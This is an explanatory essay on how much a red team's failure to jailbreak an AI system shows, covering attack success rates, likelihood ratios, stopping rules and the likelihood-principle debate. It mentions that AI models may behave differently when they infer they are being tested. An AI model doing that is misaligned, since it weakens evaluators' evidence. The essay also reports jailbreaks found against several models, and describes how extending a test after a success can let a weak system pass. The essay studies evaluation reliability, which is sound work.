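# Stopping rules, the likelihood principle and selective reporting of red-team results

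## What a red team reports when no attack succeeds, and how much that shows

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. With AI systems, people or other AI models usually do this by sending the system inputs meant to draw out behaviour its developer wants to prevent, such as help with a cyberattack. A red-team campaign is one organised search of this kind, and an attempt is one try within it. A null result is a campaign or set of attempts in which no attack succeeded.

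A null result is hard to interpret because a robust system and a weak search can both produce it. How much a reader should conclude may also depend on information missing from the recorded attempts, such as earlier tests, unpublished results and the stopping rule, which is the rule or circumstance that determines when data collection ends. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether the stopping rule matters. Under the likelihood principle, two sets of data carry the same evidence if the probability of one is the same multiple of the probability of the other under every hypothesis, and most stopping rules then make no difference. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead over many repetitions, and they generally count the stopping rule as part of the evidence. The dispute is easier to follow after the simplest case, in which a team fixes the number of attempts in advance,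 makes them all and reports them all.

### What counts as a success

Red teams traditionally described weaknesses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that they now also produce numbers. The usual number is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that searches the reply for certain words, or another language model. Its verdicts stand in for the criterion the team cares about, and they can be wrong. The criterion can be bad too. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine one that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

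They treat the observed success rate as an estimate of p, the probability that one attempt succeeds given the system, the attack's goals, the attackers' resources and the criterion for success. A stricter judge or a more skilful team changes p even if the system stays the same.

The definition of a successful attack matters most when a red team reports no successes. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. The company said at launch, in a statement that ITPro quoted, that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", and that outside red-teaming organisations had also failed to find one. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours at once.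 Within days of the launch, the US government learnt that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards. Anthropic could still write on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, because it sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones and had put everything reported by then in the minor class.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks with five bands, from informational to critical. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in the later Fable 5.1. If "critical" there means the top band of the scale, Anthropic could still have found any number of jailbreaks in the four lower bands.

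### Why developers cite null results

Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, as evidence that it is safe enough to release, and that regulators have begun to rely on them. These evaluations regularly include red teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities among the pre-release evaluations, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 covers internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's article on the Fable 5 launch, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, mentions the 1,000 hours near the company's assurance that its safeguards are "now robust enough for a general release".

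There is a decent reason to rely on such results. Nobody can show that every possible attack would fail, and Anthropic calls full robustness probably impossible for any model. A developer can offer a record of having searched hard, which is better than not having searched.

As keyhole surgery boomed, some surgeons began to claim zero mortality, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that a complication missing from a series can still happen. The medical guidance in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* is to ask of any report of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. A red team's figure of 1,000 hours partly answers the question of how long, but it leaves the thoroughness of the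 search almost entirely open and doesn't give the number of attempts.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts on a system and none succeeds. The attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. (It is hard to decide what should count as one attempt when attackers learn as they go.) Consider two hypotheses, that the system is weak and p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, or that it is strong and p is 0.1%.

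An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. This is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, for the weak system and 0.999^300, or about 0.741, for the strong system. These two numbers are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, viewed as a function of the hypothesis, so the data are fixed and p varies. The 0.049 is the probability that a weak system would withstand all 300 attempts, not the probability that the system is weak.

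Dividing one likelihood by the other gives the likelihood ratio, 0.741/0.049, which is about 15. The null result is 15 times as probable if the system is strong as it is if the system is weak. Bayes' theorem converts this into a change of belief, most simply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who began at even odds between the two hypotheses should end at 15 to 1 for the strong system, a probability of about 94%. A sceptic who began at 9 to 1 for the weak system should end at about 1.7 to 1 for the strong one, or 63%. Both readers' odds changed by the same factor, so their remaining disagreement comes from their starting odds.

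Whether a factor of 15 is enough depends on how many times worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay release unnecessarily, and Kaur derives the threshold from that ratio. Starting from even odds, the 300 attempts justify release only if the unsafe release would be no more than about 15 times as bad as the delay. Someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad needs a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes 509 clean attempts for this pair of hypotheses.

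The likelihood ratio also depends on which two hypotheses are compared. If the system with p = 1% is replaced by a moderately weak one with p = 0.5%, its likelihood is 0.222 and the ratio falls to about 3.3. A report that gives "a likelihood ratio of 15" without stating the two hypotheses leaves out most of the information.

### The p-value and the confidence bound

Frequentist statistics handles the same data without prior odds. It uses a p-value, which is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from what the hypothesis predicts as the one observed. Here the hypothesis is that p is 1%, and a system that weak should yield about three successes in 300 attempts. The team saw none, and no count is lower, so the p-value is the probability of zero successes, 0.049. The common convention is to reject a hypothesis when its p-value is below 0.05, so the team can narrowly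 reject the claim that p is 1%.

(The p-value and the success rate p are different things with unluckily similar names.)

When no attack succeeds, the p-value equals the likelihood of the weak hypothesis, but they are different quantities. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the likelihood at p = 1% would have been 0.149, the probability of exactly one success. The p-value would have been 0.198, the probability of one success or none, because it also includes the more extreme result of no successes, which would not have occurred. Which other results could have occurred depends on how the team planned to stop, and the dispute over stopping rules arises from this dependence.

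With a single success, the data would still favour the strong hypothesis by a factor of 1.5, since the likelihood is 0.222 at p = 0.1% and 0.149 at p = 1%. This is because the weak system would be expected to fail three times. Kaur finds the same pattern with 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%. She claims that a clean record can be stronger evidence than one observed failure, but at those rates both results favour the safer hypothesis, and the clean record favours it more. These comparisons concern rates. On whether any working attack exists, one reproduced success is close to decisive, and no feasible run of failed attacks provides nearly as much evidence.

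A confidence bound comes from applying the p-value test to every possible p and keeping the values it does not reject. With no success in 300 attempts, the test at the 5% level keeps all values up to 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n independent trials with no event. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace the rule to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The rule works because solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives roughly p = −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

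The 95% means that if teams used this procedure repeatedly, the bound would lie above the true p at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of a success rate below 1%. That claim requires a prior, and after a null result the choice of prior matters a good deal. With a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every p from 0 to 1, the 300 clean attempts put 95% of the probability below about 1%, in agreement with the rule of three. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, that bound is about 0.64%.

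Winkler and colleagues regard both choices as unrealistic, since each puts half the prior probability on rates above 50%. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% point is 0.11%. For a red team, if attackers broke every earlier model in a family, the prior should instead lean towards higher rates. In that case, 300 clean attempts are less reassuring than the rule of three makes them look.

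They also warn against using the bound as a best estimate in later calculations. If a deployed system will face 10,000 attempts like those in the test, the bound suggests up to 100 successes, while the mean of the distribution gives about 33 under the uniform prior and about 17 under the Jeffreys prior. They advise reporting the whole distribution so that readers can use what their decision requires.

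### Rare failures

The 300 attempts are reasonably good at detecting a success rate of 1%, but very bad at detecting lower ones. Kaur calculates the probability that a system with harm rate p shows no harmful output in n independent trials, which is again (1 − p)^n. She calls this false certification. It is the false-pass probability, the chance that a system which fails the requirement passes anyway, for a test that allows no harmful outputs. The table shows her figures for 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, beside the same calculation for 300.

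| True success rate p | Chance of no success in 300 | Chance of no success in 520 | Attempts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If all 520 prompts fail, a reader can nearly rule out a success rate of 1%. But if the rate that matters is 0.1%, a system at exactly that rate would withstand all 520 more often than not. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many attempts, and for the lowest rate in the table Kaur's requirement exceeds the 100,000 trials she considers the feasible maximum. The likelihood ratio also weakens as the rates fall. After 300 failed attempts, it favors 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 15, but 0.01% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which would hardly change anyone's mind.

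This is a problem for the kinds of harm that worry people most. A success rate of one in ten thousand is tiny for a rude reply but may be intolerable for help with a weapon, and a determined attacker can make ten thousand attempts. Kaur argues that if a category of harm lies in the rare region, larger benchmarks of the same type will not be enough to certify it, and developers will need other evidence. She does not claim that any particular category lies there, since the base rates are largely unmeasured.

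If we crudely treat each of the 1,000 hours as an independent trial, the same rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% per hour on the chance of finding a universal jailbreak, or one in roughly 330 hours. Ten full-time people would work that many hours in under a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the 1,000 hours alone cannot show that.

### A search that would have failed anyway

So far p has stood for the weakness of the system. Kaur makes the role of the searcher explicit with two probabilities: q1, the chance that one run of the procedure draws out the harm if the system is unsafe, and q0, the chance that it does so if the system is acceptably safe. After n independent runs without a success, the likelihood ratio is

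[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

She puts the unsafe hypothesis in the numerator, so values below 1 favour safety. With q1 = 1% and q0 = 0.1%, the 300 attempts give about 0.066, the reciprocal of the earlier factor of 15.

The formula shows why a failed search is weak evidence of safety if the search seldom succeeds even against an unsafe system. If a campaign would break an unsafe system 5% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, its failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Ten such failures lower the odds by a factor of 1.5. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time, and a single failure lowers the odds by a factor of 9. A high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough by itself. If the campaign also breaks safe systems 85% of the time, one failure lowers the odds by only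 a factor of 1.5.

Estimating q1 takes a positive control, a system known to have the weakness, on which the team can measure how often its procedure works. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models and almost never report the resulting rate. Public comparisons sometimes provide a rough substitute. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the same procedure succeeded on two models, its failure on the other two is stronger evidence than it would be alone. How much stronger is hard to say, because a better-defended model may have subtler weaknesses, for which q1 could be far lower.

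Kaur also worries that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. The q1 measured on the control would then be too high for the real target, and the null result would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Even given q1 and q0, the factor of 15 relied on the convenient assumption that the team chose 300 attempts in advance, tested the system once and published everything. A reader who sees only "300 attempts, no success" does not know whether the search ended at 300 because the budget ran out, the attackers gave up or the count had just become good enough to publish. The reader also does not know what the team tested before, including any earlier version of the system that an attack broke. And the report may have left out attempts, or whole campaigns, in which the system did worse.

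## Why the reason for stopping drops out of the likelihood

A log of 300 failed attempts looks the same whether the team planned to make 300 or ran out of money at that point. Most Bayesians also treat the two logs as equal evidence, because the term for why the team stopped cancels in the likelihood ratio. Frequentists reject this as a general rule, because the same data can give a different p-value under a different stopping plan.

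### The stopping part and the data part

After each attempt a team either makes another or stops, and the chance that it carries on may depend on the results so far. Call this chance c1 after the first attempt, c2 after the second, and so on, and call the outcomes of the attempts x1, x2 and so on. The probability that a campaign produces a particular record and ends after n attempts is the product of everything that had to happen:

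P(x1) × c1 × P(x2) × c2 × … × P(xn) × (1 − cn)

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the factors that concern stopping can go together:

[c1 × c2 × … × (1 − cn)] × [P(x1) × P(x2) × … × P(xn)]

The left-hand bracket is the stopping part and the right-hand bracket is the data part. For s successes in n independent attempts with success rate p, the data part is p^s (1 − p)^(n − s). (If earlier results affect later ones, each P becomes a probability given the results before it, and the same regrouping works.) If p doesn't appear in the stopping part, the stopping part is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in any likelihood ratio.

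Suppose that after every 100 attempts a manager draws a playing card and cancels the campaign if it is a heart. The first heart comes after 300 attempts, none of which succeeded. The stopping part is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.141. The data part is 0.741 for the strong system (p = 0.1%) and 0.049 for the weak one (p = 1%). The full probabilities are about 0.104 and 0.0069, and their ratio is 15, the same as for a team that fixed 300 attempts in advance.

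Under a rule such as "stop at the first success", the chance of carrying on, given the record so far, is 1 after every failure and 0 after a success, whatever p is. Testing does tend to end sooner on a weak system, but p affects the stopping point only through the results, which are already in the record.

### Which rules cancel

A stopping rule is noninformative if knowing it adds no information about the hypothesis beyond what the data provide. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, makes this precise with three conditions, roughly following Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). He gives the stopping process its own parameter, which in the card example is the chance that the manager cancels.

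1. For a given record, the stopping part does not vary with the hypothesis.
2. Every value of the success rate can occur together with every value of the stopping parameter.
3. If both quantities have probabilities, as they do in a Bayesian analysis, they are independent.

Conditions 2 and 3 exclude indirect information. If managers tended to cancel campaigns against systems they already trusted, a high chance of cancellation would be a sign of a low p, and condition 3 would fail. A rule that breaks any condition is informative, and the reader has to keep the stopping part in the calculation.

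The stopping rule principle is the claim that the same data carry the same evidence whatever noninformative stopping rule produced them. It gives researchers a great deal of freedom over when to stop. In a 1963 passage that Fletcher quotes, Edwards and colleagues wrote that one may stop when tired, when interrupted by the telephone or when the money runs out.

The University of Bath lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* illustrate the principle with an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu. Four people toss a coin. The first plans to toss it ten times, the second to stop after six heads, the third to stop after three heads in a row, and the fourth to stop when heads outnumber tails by two. All four get tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, and each plan ends at the tenth toss. If θ is the chance of heads, the probability of the sequence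 is θ^6 (1 − θ)^4 for all of them. Under the stopping rule principle, they have the same evidence about the coin.

Leonard Savage, later one of the leading Bayesians, recalled that when George Barnard explained the idea to him in 1952, he thought it "a scandal" that anyone in the profession could advance something "so patently wrong". By 1959 he could scarcely believe that people resisted it.

### Nine white-eyed flies out of twelve

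A frequentist analysis treats such plans differently. In an example that Fletcher adapts from Savage and others, researchers catch fruit flies one at a time to learn what proportion θ of the population has white eyes. They catch 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and want to test whether the two colours are equally common (θ = 1/2).

If they planned to catch 12 flies, the p-value is the probability of nine or more white-eyed flies in 12, which is 299/4096, or about 0.07. If they planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly, the p-value is the probability of catching at least nine white-eyed flies before then, which is 67/2048, or about 0.03. At the conventional 5% level, they can reject equal proportions only under the second plan.

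The number of white-eyed flies follows a binomial distribution when the total is fixed and a negative binomial distribution when the number of red-eyed flies is fixed. The two likelihoods are

- 220 θ^9 (1 − θ)^3 for the plan to catch 12 flies
- 55 θ^9 (1 − θ)^3 for the plan to stop at the third red-eyed fly

The multipliers count the orders in which the flies could have appeared. Nine white-eyed and three red-eyed flies can appear in 220 orders, but only 55 of them end with a red-eyed fly, as the second plan requires. Since neither multiplier involves θ, the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ is the same for both plans. Under both, the data favour a proportion of 3/4 over 1/2 by a factor of 4.8.

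The p-values differ because they include results that nobody observed. With 12 flies, the only more extreme results are ten, eleven or twelve with white eyes, while under the other plan the number of white-eyed flies has no upper limit. Katie Steele says in *Persistent Experimenters, Stopping Rules, and Statistical Inference* that everyone cares about the possible outcomes before an experiment, but once researchers have recorded one, the others matter only for classical (frequentist) inference. Fletcher notes that both sides agree the stopping rule matters when planning a study, if only because it affects the cost.

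### One success on the 300th attempt

Suppose a red team fails 299 times and succeeds on its 300th attempt. It may have planned to make 300 attempts and happened to succeed on the last, or planned to stop at its first success. The first plan is like stopping after 12 flies, and the second is like stopping at the third red-eyed fly.

| | 300 attempts planned | Stop at first success |
|---|---|---|
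| Probability of the result if p = 1% | 0.149 | 0.00050 |
| Probability of the result if p = 0.1% | 0.222 | 0.00074 |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| p-value for the hypothesis that p = 1% | 0.198 | 0.050 |
| 95% upper confidence bound on p | 1.57% | 1.00% |

If the plan was to make 300 attempts, the probability of exactly one success is 300p(1 − p)^299, because the success could have come on any of them. If the plan was to stop at the first success, the probability of stopping at attempt 300 is p(1 − p)^299, because the success could only have come on the last attempt. The first expression is 300 times the second for every p, so the likelihoods are proportional and a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion from both.

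Both frequentist calculations are also correct. If p is 1%, the first success comes after about 100 attempts on average, and the probability of no success in the first 299 is only 0.0495. For a team that planned to stop at its first success, that probability is the p-value, and it is just low enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level. For a team that planned to make 300 attempts regardless, a single success is much less surprising, and the p-value is 0.198.

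Many Bayesians find it absurd that the team's plan should matter here. If two members remember it differently, the strength of the evidence seems to depend on whose memory is right. The preprint *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* compares the statistician with a detective, whose assessment of a clue never depends on the rule for ending the investigation. Fletcher (2019), in *Stopping Rules as Experimental Design*, replies that a stopping rule is part of the experiment's design and no more mysterious than the other parts. I find this a convincing answer to the charge that frequentists are reading minds, since a plan can be written down. But it doesn't settle whether this part of the design bears on the evidence once the results are in. It also gives little help to readers of a red-team report that doesn't state a plan, because they can calculate the likelihood ratio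 but not the p-value.

### No success at all

The disagreement disappears when no attempt succeeds. Suppose one team plans 300 attempts and another plans to stop at its first success, with a cap of 300. Both report 300 failures. If p is 1%, the probability of that result is 0.049 under either plan, and this is also the p-value because there were no successes. The 95% bound is 0.99% for both teams. The two schools may still disagree about priors, but they agree that the choice between these two plans makes no difference to what this result shows.

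This agreement covers plans in which only a success or the cap can end the search. It does not cover a team that keeps going until the data look good, for instance by continuing after a success until it has a long enough run of failures.

In the case of the manager with the cards, the campaign would have run to 400 or 500 attempts if the hearts had come later, so a frequentist could include those possibilities in the p-value. If only longer clean records count as more extreme than 300 clean attempts, the p-value falls from 0.049 to about 0.0095. Most frequentists would refuse to do this because the cards have nothing to do with the system, and would analyse the 300 attempts as if that number had been fixed in advance. This is a form of conditioning, and Allan Birnbaum used it in 1962 to argue that frequentists had already accepted more than they realised.

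### Birnbaum's derivation

Birnbaum set out to derive the likelihood principle, the claim that data with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence about the hypotheses. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, state it as the view that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function. If the principle holds, p-values and confidence levels cannot measure evidence, because they also depend on results that did not occur. Birnbaum's two premises look much weaker than the principle.

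Under the **conditionality principle**, if a random process unrelated to the hypothesis decides which of two experiments to run, the result gives the same evidence as if the researchers had run that experiment without the random choice. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a red team makes 300 attempts or 30. It makes 300, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of no success is 0.049 with 300 attempts and 0.740 with 30, and the average of the two is about 0.39. Reporting 0.39 would make no sense when everyone knows that the team made 300 attempts. It would also overstate the evidence against a 1% success rate if the team had made only 30.

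In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger extends the point with an example in which laboratory colleagues toss a coin for the use of a good thermometer. If the side that didn't come up mattered to the analysis, then so would a bet made ten years earlier that led to someone owning the thermometer.

A summary of the data is **sufficient** if, given the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities under every hypothesis. Two results with the same sufficient summary provide the same evidence. For a fixed number of independent attempts with a constant success probability p, the number of successes is sufficient, and their order adds no evidence about p.

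The proof combines two experiments into one. One team planned 300 attempts and had one success. Another planned to stop at its first success, which came on attempt 300. The first result is 300 times as probable as the second, whatever p is. In the combined experiment, a lottery chooses between the two plans, with a chance of 1 in 301 for the fixed plan and 300 in 301 for the plan to stop at the first success.

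1. The lottery's weights offset the factor of 300. Within the lottery, "fixed plan, one success" and "stop at first success, on attempt 300" have equal probabilities for every p. Learning which of the two occurred reveals nothing about p, so by sufficiency they carry the same evidence.
2. By conditionality, "fixed plan, one success" carries the same evidence inside the lottery as outside it. The same holds for "stop at first success, on attempt 300".
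3. The two results therefore carry the same evidence outside the lottery, where the teams actually obtained them.

The same steps work for numbers other than 300 and for any two results with proportional likelihoods. The stopping rule principle follows because a noninformative stopping rule only multiplies the likelihood by a constant.

The likelihood principle makes the two one-success records equivalent without implying which hypothesis they favour. Concluding that they favour 0.1% over 1% requires the weak law of likelihood, according to which data favour the hypothesis that makes them more probable. Treating 1.5 as the strength of that support requires the strong law. *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism and the Likelihood Principle* (Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, 2020) separates the likelihood principle from these two laws, which often go by the same name.

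*The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) recounts that Ian Hacking, who formulated the law of likelihood in 1965, had changed his mind by 1972. He could no longer take the log-likelihood number "as an objective measure of anything". His objection is to the strong law, and one can share it and still accept the likelihood principle.

### Mayo's objection

Birnbaum later rejected the principle because he thought it left no way to control the probability of a mistaken interpretation. In 1975 he called it a "monster" and blamed his own formulation of conditionality. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2014) argues in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that his derivation of the principle fails.

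Mayo reads conditionality as an instruction that once researchers know which experiment produced the data, they should calculate with that experiment's probabilities and not average over others. The lottery requires the opposite. Someone with a result from the stop-at-first-success plan has to imagine that a random device chose the plan, ignore which plan it chose, and calculate for the combination. If the device is a fair coin, the combined p-value is the average of 0.198 and 0.050, about 0.124, whereas conditionality requires 0.050. Nobody can follow both instructions with the same data unless the two plans give the same p-value, and assuming that they always do amounts to assuming the likelihood principle. She concludes that the argument is either unsound or circular.

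*Statistical Science* published her article with six discussions and her *Rejoinder* (2014). In one of them, *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014), the commentator asks what justifies the frequentist principle behind her objection and wants a much fuller theory of it. The commentator also thinks Bayesians don't need Birnbaum's argument, since a form of the likelihood principle follows from the ordinary rule for conditional probability. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf state that, for a finite set of hypotheses, two results are equivalent under the likelihood principle if and only if both lead to the same posterior whatever the prior.

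The commentator also complains that Birnbaum's result misleads people into thinking they should not check their models. Mayo agrees that the likelihood principle does not rule out model checking, because it applies only after one has accepted the model. For a red team, the model includes the assumptions that attempts are independent and that p is constant. Someone who doubts either assumption can, without violating the principle, check whether successes bunch together late in the log.

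Gandenberger had already answered an earlier version of Mayo's argument. In his view, she has replaced Birnbaum's premises with rules for calculating. The premises assert only that certain results carry equal evidence, and one claim of equality cannot contradict another. A Bayesian satisfies both premises without averaging over a lottery. A frequentist cannot satisfy both and still count unobserved results as evidence, which Gandenberger says is "the whole point of Birnbaum’s proof".

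Gandenberger seems to be right on the logic, since each step of the derivation is valid if the premises are equalities. Mayo's argument still matters for whether a frequentist should grant the premises in that form. The example of the coin that chose between 300 attempts and 30 gives a good reason to ignore the attempts that a team might have made. It is less clear that the example gives a reason to treat results from an imaginary lottery as interchangeable, and a frequentist can accept the first conclusion without the second.

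### Gandenberger's proof

Durbin and Kalbfleisch tried to block the derivation by weakening a premise. In 1970, Durbin allowed conditioning only on information kept in the shortest sufficient summary. That summary merges the lottery's two results and so doesn't record which plan the lottery chose, which blocks step 2. In 1975, Kalbfleisch limited sufficiency to experiments that do not begin with a random choice between experiments, which blocks step 1. Gandenberger's proof is designed to work under both restrictions.

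He keeps conditionality, in a slightly more general form, and replaces sufficiency with a premise about experiments that can be split in two. For example, a spinner might have two red regions and two blue ones, with the red regions known to cover exactly half the area. One could spin it once, or toss a fair coin to choose between two other spinners, one with only the red regions and one with only the blue, each region doubled in size. Each region's chance of coming up is the same under both procedures, so a given result should provide the same evidence about the sizes of the regions.

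Now take any result x of any experiment, and write P(x) for its probability, which depends on the unknown p. Imagine a single spin with four possible outcomes. This is a simplified version of Gandenberger's table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ½ P(x) | ½ (1 − P(x)) |
| Bottom | ½ (1 − P(x)) | ½ P(x) |

Each row and each column adds up to ½ whatever p is, so we can split the spin by row or by column. If we split it by row, the top-left outcome is equivalent to tossing a fair coin, then running the original experiment and getting x. By conditionality, the coin toss doesn't affect the evidence, so the outcome carries the same evidence as x alone. If we split it by column, the same outcome is equivalent to tossing a fair coin, then running an experiment whose only results are yes and no, and getting a yes, which has probability P(x). Conditionality lets us ignore that coin too, so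 x carries the same evidence as a yes in the yes-or-no experiment.

For a result y whose probability is a constant fraction of P(x), a similar table with unequal rows and columns leads to the same yes-or-no experiment. In the red-team case, the fractions ½ and ½ become 300/301 and 1/301. Both x and y are then equivalent to the "yes" outcome of that experiment, and so to each other. Gandenberger's own table has extra cells, which he chooses so that Durbin's restriction blocks the argument only in special cases. Kalbfleisch's restriction does not apply, because the premise about splitting covers only experiments that do not already begin with a random choice.

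Gandenberger acknowledges that Mayo's objection, if sound, applies to this proof too. He also warns against using either proof to dismiss frequentist methods. If the likelihood principle is true, those methods do not track evidence, but people may want them for other reasons. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded much of frequentist testing, defended their tests as decision rules that would seldom go wrong in the long run. A regulator who must pass or fail many AI systems could accept the likelihood principle and still choose a testing rule because it has a low probability of passing a system that should fail.

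### Bayesians who let the stopping rule count

Bayesians can disagree about whether the stopping rule is relevant to evidence. Daniel Steel, in *A bayesian way to make stopping rules matter* (2003), points out that the answer depends on how they measure confirmation, the degree to which data support a hypothesis. Fletcher, building on Steel, notes that the stopping rule makes no difference to any measure that depends only on the prior and posterior probabilities, provided the experiments concern the same hypotheses. Some measures also depend on other quantities.

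One such measure, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true minus their probability if it is false. For 300 failed attempts planned in advance, with the strong and weak systems as the only hypotheses, the difference is 0.741 − 0.049 = 0.692 in favour of the strong system. For the same 300 failures under the manager with the cards, it falls to about 0.097, because the stopping part of 0.141 multiplies both terms and a common factor does not cancel in a subtraction as it does in a ratio.

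Steel shows that a Bayesian who adopts a measure sensitive to stopping rules must give up two other useful Bayesian principles. In a later essay, Steel argues that the usual statement of the likelihood principle combines two claims, and that Bayesians have a compelling argument for only one of them. The choice of measure does not affect what a Bayesian should believe about the system. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is the strong one is 94% whether the team planned its 300 attempts or a card ended the campaign.

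## The objection that a searcher can continue until the result looks right

After an attack succeeds, a red team can write up the success or make more attempts in the hope that the whole record will still look good. Statisticians call it optional stopping when researchers look at the results so far to decide whether to continue. Under the stopping rule principle, optional stopping needs no correction as long as the team reports every attempt. Critics reply that a persistent enough researcher could then always collect "evidence" against a true hypothesis, an objection philosophers call the foregone-conclusion argument.

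### A significant result that is sure to come

The usual example uses measurements instead of successes and failures. Each measurement comes from a normal distribution with an unknown mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n measurements has a standard error of 1/√n. If μ is zero and the researcher chose n in advance, the average will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero about 5% of the time, so a result that far out is significant at the 5% level. Now suppose the researcher instead checks the average after every measurement and stops as soon as it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

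This researcher will eventually stop with probability 1, even if μ is exactly zero. The checks at 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 measurements, and so on, show roughly why. Each sample is a hundred times as large as the one before, so the earlier measurements barely affect its average, and each check has an almost independent 5% chance of giving a significant result. If the checks continue indefinitely, one of them will eventually be significant. The wait may be extremely long, but even five equally spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%.

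In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls that the statistician I. J. Good liked to joke that frequentists could "cheat" by stopping once the result was significant and pretending to have a plane to catch. She asked him why the lesson wasn't that Bayesians are allowed to cheat. A frequentist who stopped this way would have to report the error rate of the whole procedure, while a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule.

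Her complaint is easiest to see for a Bayesian with a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all real values of μ. After n measurements, this Bayesian's distribution for μ is normal, centred on the observed average with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. When the researcher stops, the average is at least that far from zero, so the interval excludes zero. If μ is zero, the Bayesian is certain to end up 95% sure of an interval that excludes the true value.

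Peter Armitage put this objection to Savage at a forum in 1959, warning "Thou shalt be misled" to anyone who did not know how the investigation had ended. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (QRPs are questionable research practices), restates it as an unwelcome result for Bayesians who ignore the stopping rule. Berger and Wolpert accepted the calculation. In a passage Mayo quotes in an earlier post, they grant that the experimenter has made the Bayesian perceive a nonzero μ "and has done so honestly", but they hold that the Bayesian is misled "solely from a frequentist viewpoint".

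### Extending a red-team test after one success

Red teams can do the same with successes and failures. Suppose a tester requires 95% confidence that p is below 1%. A team can meet this with 299 attempts and no success, or with 473 attempts and at most one success. If p is exactly 1%, the probability of a false pass is 0.0495 for the 299-attempt test and 0.0498 for the 473-attempt test (0.0086 for no success plus 0.0412 for exactly one). A team that chooses either test in advance and sticks to it meets the 5% limit.

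Now suppose that the team starts with 299 attempts and passes the system if all of them fail. If exactly one succeeds, the team makes another 174 attempts and passes the system if all of those fail, since it then has one success in 473. A system at 1% can pass in two ways:

- No success in 299 attempts has probability 0.99^299, or 0.0495.
- Exactly one success in 299 has probability 299 × 0.01 × 0.99^298, or 0.1496. No success in the next 174 has probability 0.99^174, or 0.1740. Together they have probability 0.1496 × 0.1740, or 0.0260.

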